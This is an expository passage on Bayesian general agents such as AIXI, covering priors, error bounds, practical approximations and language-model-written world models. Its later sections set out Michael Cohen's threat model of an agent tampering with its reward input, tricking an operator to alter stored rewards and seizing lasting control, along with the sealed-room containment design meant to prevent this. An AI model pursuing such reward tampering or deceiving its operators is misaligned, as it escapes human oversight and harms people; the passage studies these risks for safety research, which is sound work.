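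Aslanides compared several of these methods in a simulated ten-by-ten maze. One square held a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75, and the agent had a hypothesis for each place the dispenser might be. The agent that used the simplest unrefuted model failed. Thompson sampling draws a model at random according to the posteriors, follows the best policy for that model for a while, and then draws again. In 50 runs, it never found the dispenser within the first 50 steps, and it took much longer to get started than planning with the mixture.

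The simplest-model agent had an advantage when the dispenser gave a reward every time and was near the start, because it searched the squares systematically, starting with the nearest. The mixture planner had equal priors for all locations and gave too much weight to remote corners of the maze. Aslanides notes that AIXI's prior combines the strengths of both agents, because it favours simple hypotheses without discarding the others.

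### The prior 2^(−K)

AIXI's prior gives a world-model ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)). K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν on a chosen universal Turing machine, one that can simulate any other Turing machine. Each extra bit halves the weight, so if the charging machine's shortest program is one bit longer than the coin machine's, the charging machine gets half the coin machine's weight. If they are the only two hypotheses in the class, rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the priors used above, 1/3 and 2/3 respectively.

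The rule weights each world-model by the probability that fair coin tosses would spell out its program, which is 2^(−K) for a program of K bits. No program is the beginning of another, so the tosses can never spell out two at once. The weights of all world-models therefore add up to at most 1, even though there are infinitely many. If they add up to less than 1, one can rescale them.

With this prior, choosing the most probable model amounts to choosing the shortest description of the record. The description has two parts, a program for the model and a code for the percepts given the actions. If a model gives the percepts probability p, an efficient code needs about log₂(1/p) bits. The total to minimise is:

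K(ν) + log₂(1/ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ))

For the six-step record, the code takes 3 bits with the coin machine and about 1.42 bits with the charging machine. The charging machine's program is one bit longer, but its total is still about 0.58 bits shorter. This matches its posterior odds of 3:2, since 2^0.58 is about 1.5. Leike calls this method minimum description length, or MDL. Unlike the crude method above, it counts how well a model predicted the record, not only whether the record refuted it.

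The prior depends on the choice of universal machine. On a different universal machine, the charging machine might have the shorter program by one bit. The priors would then be 2/3 and 1/3, and the same record would give posteriors of 6/7 and 1/7 instead of 3/5 and 2/5.

The invariance theorem limits this dependence. A program written for one universal machine can run on another with a translator in front of it. If the longer of the two translators, one for each direction, is c bits long, switching machines changes K(ν) by at most c bits and the weight 2^(−K(ν)) by a factor of at most 2^c. The constant c is the same for every hypothesis, but it can be very large. A difference of 100 bits gives one hypothesis 2^100 times the weight of another, and the agent would need evidence that doubles the odds 100 times to cancel it.

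Leike notes that for this reason any guarantee about a finite period depends on the choice of universal machine. For pure prediction, even a terrible choice does no harm in the long run. But it can do lasting harm to agents that choose their own actions, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions priors with which AIXI never comes to act optimally.

### A limit on total error

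The prior also limits how many wrong predictions an agent can make. The argument is simplest if the true environment, μ, is deterministic and the agent always guesses the percept that the mixture makes most probable. If the guess is wrong, the true percept had a probability of at most 1/2, because the wrong one was at least as probable. Each mistake therefore at least halves the mixture's probability for the record. But the true environment gives the record probability 1, so the mixture's probability can never fall below the prior w(μ). With the prior 2^(−K(μ)), the agent makes at most K(μ) mistakes in total. If the environment has a program of 100 bits, the agent makes at most 100 mistakes.

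In a random environment, even an agent that knows μ will guess wrong sometimes, so one compares probabilities instead of counting mistakes. At each step, take the difference between the mixture's probability and the true probability for every possible percept, square these differences and add them up. Veness and colleagues prove that, if μ is in the model class, the expected total over all steps is at most:

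ln(1/w(μ))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With the prior 2^(−K), the limit becomes K(μ) × ln 2, or about 0.69 × K(μ).

The proof has three steps:

- For any two distributions y and z, Σ (yᵢ − zᵢ)² is at most Σ yᵢ × ln(yᵢ/zᵢ). The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far z is from y. The squared error at each step is therefore at most the divergence of the mixture's prediction from the true one.
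- By the chain rule, the expected divergences at the separate steps add up to the divergence for the whole run, which is the expected value of ln(μ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) / ξ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ)).
- The mixture is a sum that includes the term w(μ) × μ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ), and no term is negative. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore at most 1/w(μ).

Veness and colleagues state the result for any fixed sequence of actions. It also holds if a policy chooses the actions, because the policy's factors cancel in the ratio.

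If the agent has a charging machine and its prior for that machine is 1/3, the limit is ln 3, or about 1.10. Suppose the agent presses at every step. The lamp never lights, and the mixture's probability for a light falls from 1/3 to 1/4, 1/6, 1/10 and so on as the coin machine loses weight. The squared errors add up to about 0.43, well below the limit. For any policy, an error of 0.1 in the probability of a light adds 0.02 to the total, since the probability of a dark lamp is also wrong by 0.1. The expected number of steps with an error that large is therefore at most about 55. The limit does not restrict when those steps occur, so they may come late in the agent's life.

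### On-policy convergence

An agent that plans needs accurate predictions about more than its next percept. Leike proves a result about values, which depend on the whole future. Suppose the true environment μ is in the model class with a prior above 0, and the agent follows some policy π. Then, with probability 1:

V_ξ^π(h) − V_μ^π(h) → 0 as the history h grows

The agent eventually predicts correctly how much reward its own policy will earn. The proof uses a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If a distribution gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true distribution, its predictions about the whole future approach the true ones as observations accumulate. The mixture meets this condition because it includes μ with a positive weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weights on future rewards add up to 1, the policy's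 values under the mixture and under μ differ by at most the largest disagreement between the two distributions about the probability of any future event, so the values converge too.

Convergence does not require the agent to identify the true environment. Suppose an agent with a charging machine alternates between WAIT and PRESS. Under both hypotheses, every press has a 1/2 chance of success, so the posteriors stay at 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The agent never learns which machine it has, even though its on-policy accuracy is perfect from the first step. The theorem does not cover the value of policies that the agent doesn't follow.

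Leike proves the same convergence for an agent that uses the MDL model instead of the mixture. Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for the most probable model. In the limit, their agent correctly predicts the coming episode under both its own policy and the human mentor's. Leike warns that the selected model may keep changing forever, even as its predictions become accurate. After each change, the agent must predict with a different model, which requires more computation.

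### If the truth is not in the class

The convergence theorem and the limit of ln(1/w(μ)) both assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. Statisticians call this the realisable case.

The total squared error can grow without limit if the true machine is not among the hypotheses. Suppose each WAIT charges an empty cell with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the agent considers only the original charging machine and the coin machine. If it alternates between WAIT and PRESS, the mixture always gives a press a 1/2 chance of success, although the true chance is 0.6. The total squared error therefore grows by 0.02 with each press.

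Posteriors add up to 1 even if every hypothesis is false, so the agent can't detect this problem from them. If the agent often presses twice in a row, the coin machine's posterior falls towards 0 because the second press always fails. The original charging machine's posterior approaches 1, but only because that hypothesis predicts better than the one alternative.

Veness and colleagues prove a more general limit that allows for this. For any ρ in the class, the expected total squared error over n steps is at most ln(1/w(ρ)) plus the divergence of ρ from the true environment over those steps. In the example, this divergence grows by about 0.0201 per press, so the limit is close to the lowest possible. If the divergence grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average error per step still falls to 0. So if the mixture keeps predicting badly, the class contains no good model of the environment.

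A mixture can sometimes predict well even when it doesn't include the true hypothesis. Leike's example is a coin whose bias is a number that no program can compute, so no computable hypothesis has exactly this bias, but some come arbitrarily close. The mixture's predictions for the next toss become accurate except on a vanishing fraction of tosses. But its predictions about the infinite future can remain completely wrong. It gives probability 0 to the long-run share of heads being exactly the true bias, when the correct probability is 1.

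Researchers usually make the assumption plausible by using a very large class, such as all computable environments. Leike supports this by pointing out that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that a physical system of finite size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. But a class this large requires a great deal of computation. Cohen and colleagues call their agent extremely intractable because it would have to simulate the entire world, along with many alternative worlds. Even the class of all computable environments leaves out any world that contains AIXI itself, since AIXI is not computable.

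## Sets of hypotheses that a computer can search

No computer can search the class of all computable environments, so an agent that has to run on a real machine needs a smaller class. The smaller class can keep the same signature. For example, it can contain only hypotheses that depend on a limited number of recent steps, or only programs that a language model proposes.

### How far out of reach AIXI is

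Leike and Hutter prove that no program can compute AIXI's choices, whichever universal machine defines its prior. If one could, a second program could use it to predict AIXI's next action and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent takes the predicted actions. After the first deviation, it would give a reward of 1 at every step forever. This environment is computable, so AIXI's class includes it with some prior weight w above 0. AIXI always receives 0 in this environment when it follows its own policy, so by on-policy convergence the value it expects from that policy eventually falls below w. But the environment is deterministic and matches the history exactly, so its weight never drops below w. A single deviation has value 1 in this environment, the highest possible, so a deviation's value under the mixture is at least w. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

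A weaker requirement is limit computability, which means that some program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer, even if nobody can tell when they are close enough. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to guide practical research. AIXI as originally defined is not limit computable for some universal machines. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and confirming a tie is harder than finding the larger of two unequal values. The other is that, for an endless interaction, the original definition counts rewards only in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter make AIXI limit computable by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and by also counting rewards that arrive before a future ends.

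If an agent knows its environment, and that environment never stops producing percepts, a program can compute a near-optimal policy for it. AIXI is therefore incomputable because of its class of hypotheses. When a policy is only limit computable, a program's successive guesses converge to it, but they may take arbitrarily long to become useful.

### Predicting from recent history

Veness and colleagues built a working approximation of AIXI in 2010. Like AIXI, it plans with a Bayes mixture, but each hypothesis predicts from a limited number of recent bits. For the charging machine, we can encode the action as 0 for WAIT and 1 for PRESS, and the percept as 0 for (dark, 0) and 1 for (light, 1).

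Each hypothesis is a tree of contexts. To predict the next percept, the agent starts at the root and reads the history backwards, beginning with the action it has just chosen. Each bit selects a branch until the path reaches a leaf, which stores how many 0s and 1s have followed that context. If the leaf has counted *a* 0s and *b* 1s, the probability that the next bit is 1 is (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1). A new leaf therefore gives 1/2, and a leaf with three 1s and one 0 gives 0.7. Actions help select the leaf, but the agent never predicts or counts them, so each tree treats them as inputs.

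A tree that reads only the latest action has two leaves, one for WAIT and one for PRESS. A tree that reads 21 bits covers the latest eleven actions and the ten percepts between them. This is enough to count WAITs up to 10, as the eleven-state summary of the charging machine does, though the machine needs only one bit of memory.

The number of possible trees grows extremely fast. There are 2 trees with a depth of at most 1, 26 with a depth of at most 3, and 458,330 with a depth of at most 5. The agent avoids listing them by using an algorithm called context tree weighting. It stores one full tree with counts at every node, and calculates a probability for each node from the bottom up:

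P(node) = 1/2 × P(counts at this node) + 1/2 × P(first branch) × P(second branch)

The first term covers all trees that stop at this node, and the second covers all trees that continue. At the maximum depth every tree has to stop, so the node's probability comes from its own counts alone. Multiplying out the formula at the root gives a mixture over all the trees, each with prior 2^(−L), where L is the number of bits needed to describe the tree's shape. Small trees therefore get more weight, much as short programs do in AIXI. A new bit changes the counts only along one path from the root, so the work per bit grows with the depth and not with the number of trees.

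The five-step run from earlier (WAIT, PRESS, WAIT, WAIT, PRESS, with a light only at the end) shows the calculation for a depth of 1. One tree groups all five observations together, and the counting rule gives its four 0s and one 1 a probability of 7/256. The other tree has a separate leaf for each action. The three 0s in its WAIT leaf have probability 5/16, and the 0 and 1 in its PRESS leaf have probability 1/8, for a product of 10/256. The priors are equal, so the second tree's posterior is 10/17. Under the mixture, the probability of a light is now 0.40 after PRESS and 0.18 after WAIT.

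If a percept has several bits, the agent uses a separate mixture of trees for each bit. Each tree's predictions can also depend on the earlier bits of the same percept, so the mixtures can represent connections between the observation and the reward.

### Sampling instead of exact planning

Exact planning must consider every combination of actions and percepts. The charging machine has two of each, so looking ten steps ahead means considering more than a million futures. Veness and colleagues instead use a form of Monte Carlo tree search to sample a limited number of futures from the mixture. Each simulated future starts from the present history. The search favours actions that have earned high rewards or that it has rarely tried at points it has visited before. It chooses actions at random beyond those points until it reaches the planning horizon. The agent then takes the action with the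 highest average reward. These averages approach the exact values as the number of simulations grows.

During a simulation, the agent adds the imagined percepts to its history and updates the trees, then reverses the updates afterwards. The search can therefore account for what the agent would learn from an action. But the horizon in the experiments was only 2 to 12 steps, too short for many benefits of learning to appear, so Veness and colleagues also made the agent sometimes act at random during learning.

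They tested the agent on nine tasks without giving it the rules. At intervals they switched off the random actions and measured the average reward over 5,000 steps. The table gives results for the eight smaller tasks, at the amount of experience that sufficed for optimal or nearly optimal play:

| Task | Main difficulty | Steps of experience | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four squares | all observations are identical | 5,000 | 0.50 |
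| Cheese maze | some squares look alike | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | a sound indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | the agent must sit to listen and stand to open a door | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | all observations are identical | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | the agent has to learn which moves are legal | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | the opponent repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 0.25 |
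| Kuhn poker | the opponent's card is hidden | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

The agent matched or beat two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on the tasks where Veness and colleagues compared them. A simpler planner, which tried each first action and then continued at random, did about as well as the agent's usual planner on most tasks. But in the extended tiger task, where the agent has to listen, stand up and open a door in the right order, the simpler planner scored −0.97 and the usual one scored 3.97.

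The ninth task was a version of the video game Pac-Man in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and flee from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Each step of the game takes 26 bits, and the trees use about 96 bits of history, so the agent's predictions depended on fewer than four steps. It could not use anything it had seen earlier to work out where it was in the maze.

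Greater depth would not always help. No finite context is always enough for the channel that sends a random bit whenever its count of 1s is odd, although a transducer needs only two states. Deep trees also need more experience, because each leaf learns only from its own context. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound. They proposed replacing the recent bits with arbitrary yes-or-no questions about the history, which would keep the calculation fast, but someone would still have to choose the questions.

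### Programs written by language models

More recent systems use language models to propose hypotheses as ordinary computer code. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five games. It then wrote a Python program with functions for the following:

- the next state, given a state and an action
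- the legal actions in a state
- what each player observes in a state
- each player's reward
- the probabilities of chance events, such as dice rolls

Together these functions form a transducer. It is deterministic except for chance events, which the program represents as moves by an extra player. This chance player has the same role as the noise tape of a four-tape Turing machine. For each player, the opponents are also part of the environment. The program specifies their legal moves but not which ones they will choose, so the agent assumes that any legal move is possible.

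The system turns every recorded step into tests of whether the program reproduces the state, the observation, the rewards and the legal actions. A program's score is the share of tests it passes. If it fails one, the language model receives the error and writes a new version. The search keeps several versions and gives priority to repairing those that score well or have had few repairs. It stops when a program passes every test or after 500 calls to the language model.

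This scoring is much cruder than Bayes' rule. The tests don't check the probabilities of chance events, so a charging machine whose WAIT succeeds one time in ten could pass as easily as one whose WAIT succeeds half the time. The language model has to take these probabilities from the written rules. The agent also plans with a single program instead of a mixture, so it has no reason to explore. Although the class can in principle contain any program, the search covers only those that the language model writes.

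In games with hidden information, the language model also writes a function that takes a player's observations and actions and guesses one possible full history, including the hidden events. The system runs the main program on this history and checks that it reproduces what the player saw. The function is a rough substitute for a belief state, because the check ensures that each guess is possible but not that guesses occur in the right proportions. For the charging machine, a function that always guessed "charged" after one WAIT would pass the check, and the agent would then expect every PRESS after a WAIT to succeed.

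The recordings usually showed the hidden states, which the players could not see during play. In a harder version, the recordings contained only one player's observations and actions, and the system dropped all tests of hidden states. In a bargaining game, the guessing function's accuracy on new games fell from 100% to 67%.

The resulting agent searched 1,000 simulated futures per move. Its opponents were Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, and the same kind of planner with the game's true rules. These are the results for the five games without hidden information, over 200 games against each opponent:

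| Game | Wins against Gemini | Of these, by forfeit | Wins and losses against the true-rules planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 15 and 185 |
| Connect four | 200 | 3 | 97 and 103 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (the rest drawn) | 0 | all drawn |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe | 182 | 0 | 125 and 75 |
| Generalised chess | 200 | 189 | 67 and 60 |

Lehrach and colleagues report that their agent beat or matched Gemini in nine of ten games, including four of the five with hidden information. Many of the wins came from Gemini failing to make a legal move in time, but those in connect four and generalised tic-tac-toe were real victories. In gin rummy, even 500 calls did not produce an accurate program, and the best programs failed more than a fifth of the tests on new games.

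In backgammon, the programs passed 99.9% of the tests on new games, yet the agent lost 185 of 200 games to the planner that used the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two planners as similarly good, which does not fit this result.

### Passing every test and still losing

A program can pass every test and still lack a rule that decides games. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, shows this with a small chess variant in which the player with more pieces wins if neither side has won after 100 moves. This rule decides about half of the games between skilled players but only 2.5% of games between random players, so the chance that 40 random games never show it is 0.975^40, or about 36%.

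Aguilar Martín had a language model write twenty programs from a set of rules that omitted this one. Nine of them reproduced every recorded step, and in all nine cases the recordings happened to include no game decided by the missing rule. Agents that planned with these programs scored 34.5% against an opponent with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win, whereas equally informed players scored about 50% against each other. Other errors in the programs may account for part of the gap. Agents that planned with a handwritten program lacking only this rule scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for equally informed players.

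More examples of the missing rule did not lead the language models to add it. Aguilar Martín concludes that they translated the rules they were given but did not infer new ones. The experiments used models from the GPT-5 family, and stronger models may do better. Testing candidates on separate recordings, as *Mind-Studio* (2026) does to choose among its programs, would not reveal the missing rule if those recordings also lack examples of it. Aguilar Martín recommends testing a program on the situations a planner would reach.

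### Many small programs

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines hundreds of small programs instead of looking for one large one. The combined model takes all observations and actions so far and returns a distribution over the next observation. It does not predict rewards, so someone has to supply the reward rule. Each observation is a list of objects with their positions and speeds, from an object detector that the researchers adjusted by hand for each game.

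A language model writes the small programs, each of which describes one regularity, such as a character dying when it touches a skull. The system adds some noise to each prediction so that no outcome gets probability 0. It then raises each program's probabilities to the power of a weight, multiplies them together and rescales the result to sum to 1. Where a program makes no prediction, it gives all outcomes equal probability, so it has no effect on the result. For example, if one program gives a lit lamp probability 0.9 and another makes no prediction about the lamp, their rescaled product with weights of 1 is still 0.9, whereas an equal mixture of the two would give 0.7.

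The system chooses the weights that make the recorded observations most probable, then removes programs with low weights. Each program can read the whole history, so the system has no separate hidden state. Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose this form so that they could add or change one program without rewriting the others.

They tested the model on two Atari games, after a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 further steps of play. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the agent averaged −12.3. An agent using WorldCoder, which writes a single program, averaged −17, and random play averaged −20.7. PPO, a standard learning algorithm without a world-model, reached 17, but only after 20 million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent was the only one to collect the first key, though in a separate test it succeeded in only 5 of 9 attempts.

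In that test, the model predicted the next observation exactly in only 31% of random frames. Without extra rules that exclude physically impossible scenes, accuracy was still 30%, but the agent succeeded in only 2 of 9 attempts. Average accuracy can therefore stay almost the same while a model's usefulness for planning changes a lot.

To keep the calculation manageable, the model predicts each feature of an observation separately, given the history, so it cannot represent dependencies between features as a joint distribution can. If the charging machine had two lamps that always lit together, the model would still give probability 1/4 to the first lamp lighting alone on a PRESS after one WAIT.

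## Hypotheses that differ only about untried actions

Suppose a second machine behaves just like the charging machine, except that ten WAITs in a row jam it, so that no later PRESS ever lights the lamp. An agent that alternates between WAIT and PRESS can't tell which of the two it has. Both machines give the same probability to every record the agent produces, so the odds between them stay equal to the prior odds.

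Unlike the two-state machine and its version with stored tosses, these machines compute different functions, so an experiment could tell them apart. After ten WAITs, a PRESS lights the lamp with probability 1023/1024 on the original machine and 0 on the jamming one. A single press would almost settle which machine it is, but if the machine jams, the press ruins it. Off-policy predictions are predictions about what would follow actions that the agent's policy does not take. In an online discussion of a draft of the sealed-room paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Michael Cohen remarks that such predictions "don't get tested".

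### Accuracy on-policy

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

d(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)|, over all events E

Cohen and colleagues use it to define how accurate a world-model is under the policy that the agent follows. After a history h, a world-model ν is ε-accurate on-policy if:

d(μ^π(· | h), ν^π(· | h)) ≤ ε

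Here μ^π and ν^π are the distributions over histories that μ and ν give under the policy π. An event can concern the whole future, such as the lamp never lighting again, so the distance limits how much the two distributions can disagree about anything that happens later.

The distance between a hypothesis and the true machine can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the agent's policy. Suppose the true machine is the original and the hypothesis is the jamming one. If the agent alternates forever, the distance is 0. If, with probability 0.01, the agent waits ten times in a row once and then goes back to alternating, the distance is 0.01, because the event "ten WAITs in a row, and a light at some later time" has probability 0.01 on the original machine and 0 on the jamming one. If the agent chooses each action by tossing a fair coin, it will eventually wait ten times in a row, after 2,046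 steps on average, and the distance is 1.

The agent's choice of model also affects which errors it discovers, because it tends to test predictions of reward and avoid actions that it predicts will lead to a loss. Under a "jackpot" hypothesis, for example, ten WAITs in a row unlock the machine and every later PRESS earns a reward. An agent that planned many steps ahead with this model would wait ten times and find out whether it was true. If it planned with the jamming model, it would avoid ten WAITs in a row and never find out whether that model was true, so the error could last forever.

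### The box and the camera

Cohen describes a more worrying pair of hypotheses in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview about a later paper with Hutter and Michael Osborne. A magic box accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent's computer treats the result as the reward. Cohen makes the box magic to set aside the difficulty of measuring how good the world is.

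Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. Under the distal model, the reward is the number on the box. Under the proximal model, it is the number the camera sees, which is closer to the agent's computer. In other models, the reward is the number at some point between these two or beyond them, such as the number sent down the wire. All these models predict the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

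An agent could distinguish the two models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The distal model predicts that the reward will still match the box, while the proximal model predicts that it will match the paper. Cohen expects the distal model to fail, because the computer receives whatever the camera sees. The signature implies the same result, because the reward in a history is the number the agent received. The true environment μ generates those numbers, so its rewards match the proximal model's prediction. The distal model describes what the designers wanted to reward, but it wrongly predicts the result of this untried action.

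If the distal model were true, an agent that maximised its reward would improve the world. If the proximal model were true, its best plan would be to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. Cohen argues that a long-lived agent would put almost unlimited resources into this. If it could raise its chance of receiving full reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it would do so, because its goal includes no penalty for using resources.

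### When an agent would run the experiment

Cohen's argument has six assumptions, and the interview also covers conditions under which most of them would fail:

| Assumption about a very advanced agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would | Narrow tasks that a fixed policy can do without such reasoning |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents designed to plan differently, one of which Cohen has constructed in theory |
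| It does not consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one from the start | Chess and other narrow tasks |
| Experiments cost it little | Agents that care only about their next few rewards |
| Some course of action would let it take lasting control of its reward | An agent in a secure enclosure |
| It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win | Cohen considers this one clear |

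The third assumption concerns the prior. A test is worth running if the probability that it reveals something useful, multiplied by the reward gained from knowing it, exceeds the reward given up to run the test. Suppose the proximal model has a probability of one in a billion and the agent cares about only five more rewards, each at most 1. The test is then worth at most five billionths of a unit of reward. Under the prior 2^(−K), the proximal model starts with about a billionth of the distal model's weight if its program is 30 bits longer.

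Cohen concedes that this may happen in chess. "I get reward when I win" is a very simple hypothesis. The alternative has to describe a planet with a computer that simulates a chess game and sends a reward someone could interfere with. A rational agent would spend no time on that alternative, and it is hard to see how chess moves could test it. But an agent that works in the wider world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model needs few extra bits.

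One of the interviewers suggested showing the agent some blocked cameras during training and telling it that those rewards do not count. Someone would have to send that message, perhaps by pressing a button. The proximal model can then become "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which fits the record as well as before. This version is slightly longer, though, and Cohen thinks enough complications of this kind might make the agent disregard it. He would like researchers to investigate whether this is reasonable.

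The interview also discusses an objection associated with Alex Turner, that a trained agent does not optimise reward. Training selects agents that behave in rewarded ways, and such an agent need not want reward or even know that rewards exist. Cohen replies that an agent that has to keep learning new tasks must treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal, and that it can interfere with those observations whatever they are called. On this account, an agent that "just wants to win at chess" has an enormous bias towards the distal model. The two sides can therefore describe the same agent in their own terms, but this doesn't show how strong the bias will be in a real system. Cohen supports the assumptions with reasons and thought experiments, and the conclusion is no more certain than the least certain assumption.

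### What a world-model is a model of

The sealed-room agent is meant to make the fifth assumption fail. The agent shares the room with a human operator, who types its observations and rewards, and it tries to maximise only the current episode's rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. Power over the outside world therefore comes too late to raise those rewards.

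However, the agent also has to believe this, and its record is also consistent with other beliefs. Cohen and colleagues point out that the rewards are "set in silicon", in a computer's memory. One world-model might output the reward that the operator gives, and another the reward that the computer has stored. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both can be accurate on-policy. An agent that planned with the second model might try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that changes the stored number.

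They want to call a world-model benign if the rewards in it are not caused by outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode have caused. But they note that this has a "type-error". The output of a world-model is a value of a function, and no event in the world can cause it. So they first define what it means for a world-model to model something:

- A feature of the world is a function that takes a state of the real world and returns a number between 0 and 1. It may be undefined for some states.
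- A feature is properly timed if it is defined at least once between any two consecutive actions, whatever the agent does.
- A world-model models such a feature if, for every sequence of actions and at every step, the reward it outputs has the same distribution as the feature would have in the real world.
- A world-model is benign if it models a feature that does not depend on outside events caused by the actions of the same episode.

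The definition covers every sequence of actions, including those that would put paper between the box and the camera. The number on the box and the number that the camera sees are therefore different features. A model that matches both numbers during normal operation can model at most one of them.

The definition does not restrict what counts as a feature. The computer in the room stores all the agent's past actions, so a contrived feature could combine this record with some source of chance in the room to produce a number with any distribution. Such a feature could match the reward output of nearly any world-model, including the one in which tampering increases reward, and that model would then count as benign. The definition needs a rule that admits only natural features, such as the number the operator types. Cohen and colleagues leave aside what the state of the real world is, and say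 that making even a simple feature mathematically precise would be an enormous project.

### The memory penalty

Cohen and colleagues change the four-tape Turing machine to favour benign models. They add a second work tape with only ℓ cells and divide the computation into two phases. During an episode, the machine can't move its head along the unlimited work tape, so it has to predict observations and rewards using the short tape. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape but can't output anything.

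A model can therefore leave the outside world frozen during an episode and compute afterwards what happened there. For a reward to depend on what the operator will do outside, the model has to simulate that within the ℓ cells before the episode ends. The prior penalises this because it is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so each extra cell multiplies a model's weight by β.

Of the two charging machines, the original needs one cell of memory. The jamming machine also has to count the WAITs and remember whether it has jammed, so it has 20 states and needs five cells. If β is 1/10, the four extra cells reduce its weight by a factor of 10,000. If the agent only alternates, its record will never reverse this. The penalty depends only on a model's size, so the agent will still favour the smaller, false model if the real machine jams after ten WAITs.

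A machine with a limited tape could store additional information in its computation state. In the 2021 version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues therefore measure memory as ℓ + log₂ S, where S is the number of computation states. Doubling S increases this measure by as much as adding one tape cell.

Their theorem says that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually plans only with benign models. The proof combines three statements:

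- The selected model eventually becomes ε-accurate on-policy, by on-policy convergence.
- If β is small enough, the selected model eventually uses no more memory than μ, with high probability. Suppose μ starts with 1,000 times the combined weight of all larger models. The chance that the agent selects larger models infinitely often is then at most 1 in 1,000.
- Any model that is ε-accurate on-policy but not benign uses more memory than μ, if ε is small enough. This is an assumption, which they call the Space Requirements Assumption.

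Together these leave only benign models. But the penalty also applies to the true environment μ, lowering its weight w(μ). If μ needs a million cells and β is 1/100, then ln(1/w(μ)) is at least 4.6 million. Since ln(1/w(μ)) is the limit on total squared error for an agent that predicts with the mixture, a harsher penalty allows far more error before the predictions become accurate.

A commenter on the draft, which used a different penalty, questioned whether any penalty was needed. The commenter's reasoning was that if the agent acts on a model that wrongly predicts reward from tampering, that model loses weight, so the agent can misbehave only finitely many times. Cohen answered that the safety result should not depend on dangerous behaviour in the meantime. The theorem does not fully achieve this, since the selected model may be neither accurate nor benign early on. Letting a human choose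 all the actions in the first episodes helps only partly, because it also delays the point at which the agent's model of its own policy becomes accurate.

### Testing the memory assumption

The Space Requirements Assumption is based on the intuition that modelling the room and part of the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. To look for evidence, Cohen and colleagues used a public leaderboard of agents for OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments. For each of ten environments, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median and compared the width of its widest hidden layer with the number of variables in the environment's state.

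Larger environments generally had wider networks. The network for an environment with 2 variables had a width of 20, and those for the two largest environments had widths of 400 and 1,600. But those two environments both had 24 variables, and the network for an environment with 3 variables had a width of only 8. The networks also chose actions, which is a different task from modelling an environment, and their designers had no particular reason to make them as small as possible. Cohen and colleagues present the result only as a sign that researchers can investigate the assumption, and suggest comparing environments where one fully contains the other.

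Even that test would miss a difficulty with the assumption. The true model μ must give the right probabilities for every possible action, while rival models need to be accurate only about the actions the agent takes. Suppose ten WAITs in a row make the charging machine draw 100 random bits and repeat them on its lamp forever. A true model needs at least 100 cells to store those bits. An agent that alternates between actions never triggers the draw, so a model with one cell is just as accurate for that agent and leaves 99 cells for something else.

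In the sealed room, μ must model the operator's reply to any text the agent might display. A rival model could leave out the replies to texts the agent never displays and use the saved memory to model a small part of the outside world. It could then be accurate on-policy, smaller than μ and not benign. The assumption excludes such models but is not a reason to think there are none. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it might follow from other reasonable assumptions, but they do not propose any.

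### Exploration with a mentor

An agent could test hypotheses about untried actions instead of relying on a prior to choose between them. But a curious agent is dangerous, because some untried actions are disastrous. In the online discussion, Cohen says such an agent "has to try killing everyone just to check" that this is not a cheat code. The sealed-room agent therefore explores only by handing an episode to a human mentor.

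The agent has a posterior over world-models and another over the mentor's possible policies. The expected information gain, IG, is the average divergence between these posteriors before and after an episode with the mentor in control. It determines the probability of handing over:

min(1, η × IG), where η is a positive constant

Suppose the agent gives equal probability to the original and the jamming machine. If it is certain that the mentor will wait ten times and then press, it expects to gain about 0.99 bits of information, out of the one bit needed to tell the hypotheses apart. If it is certain that the mentor will only alternate, it expects to gain no information and does not ask.

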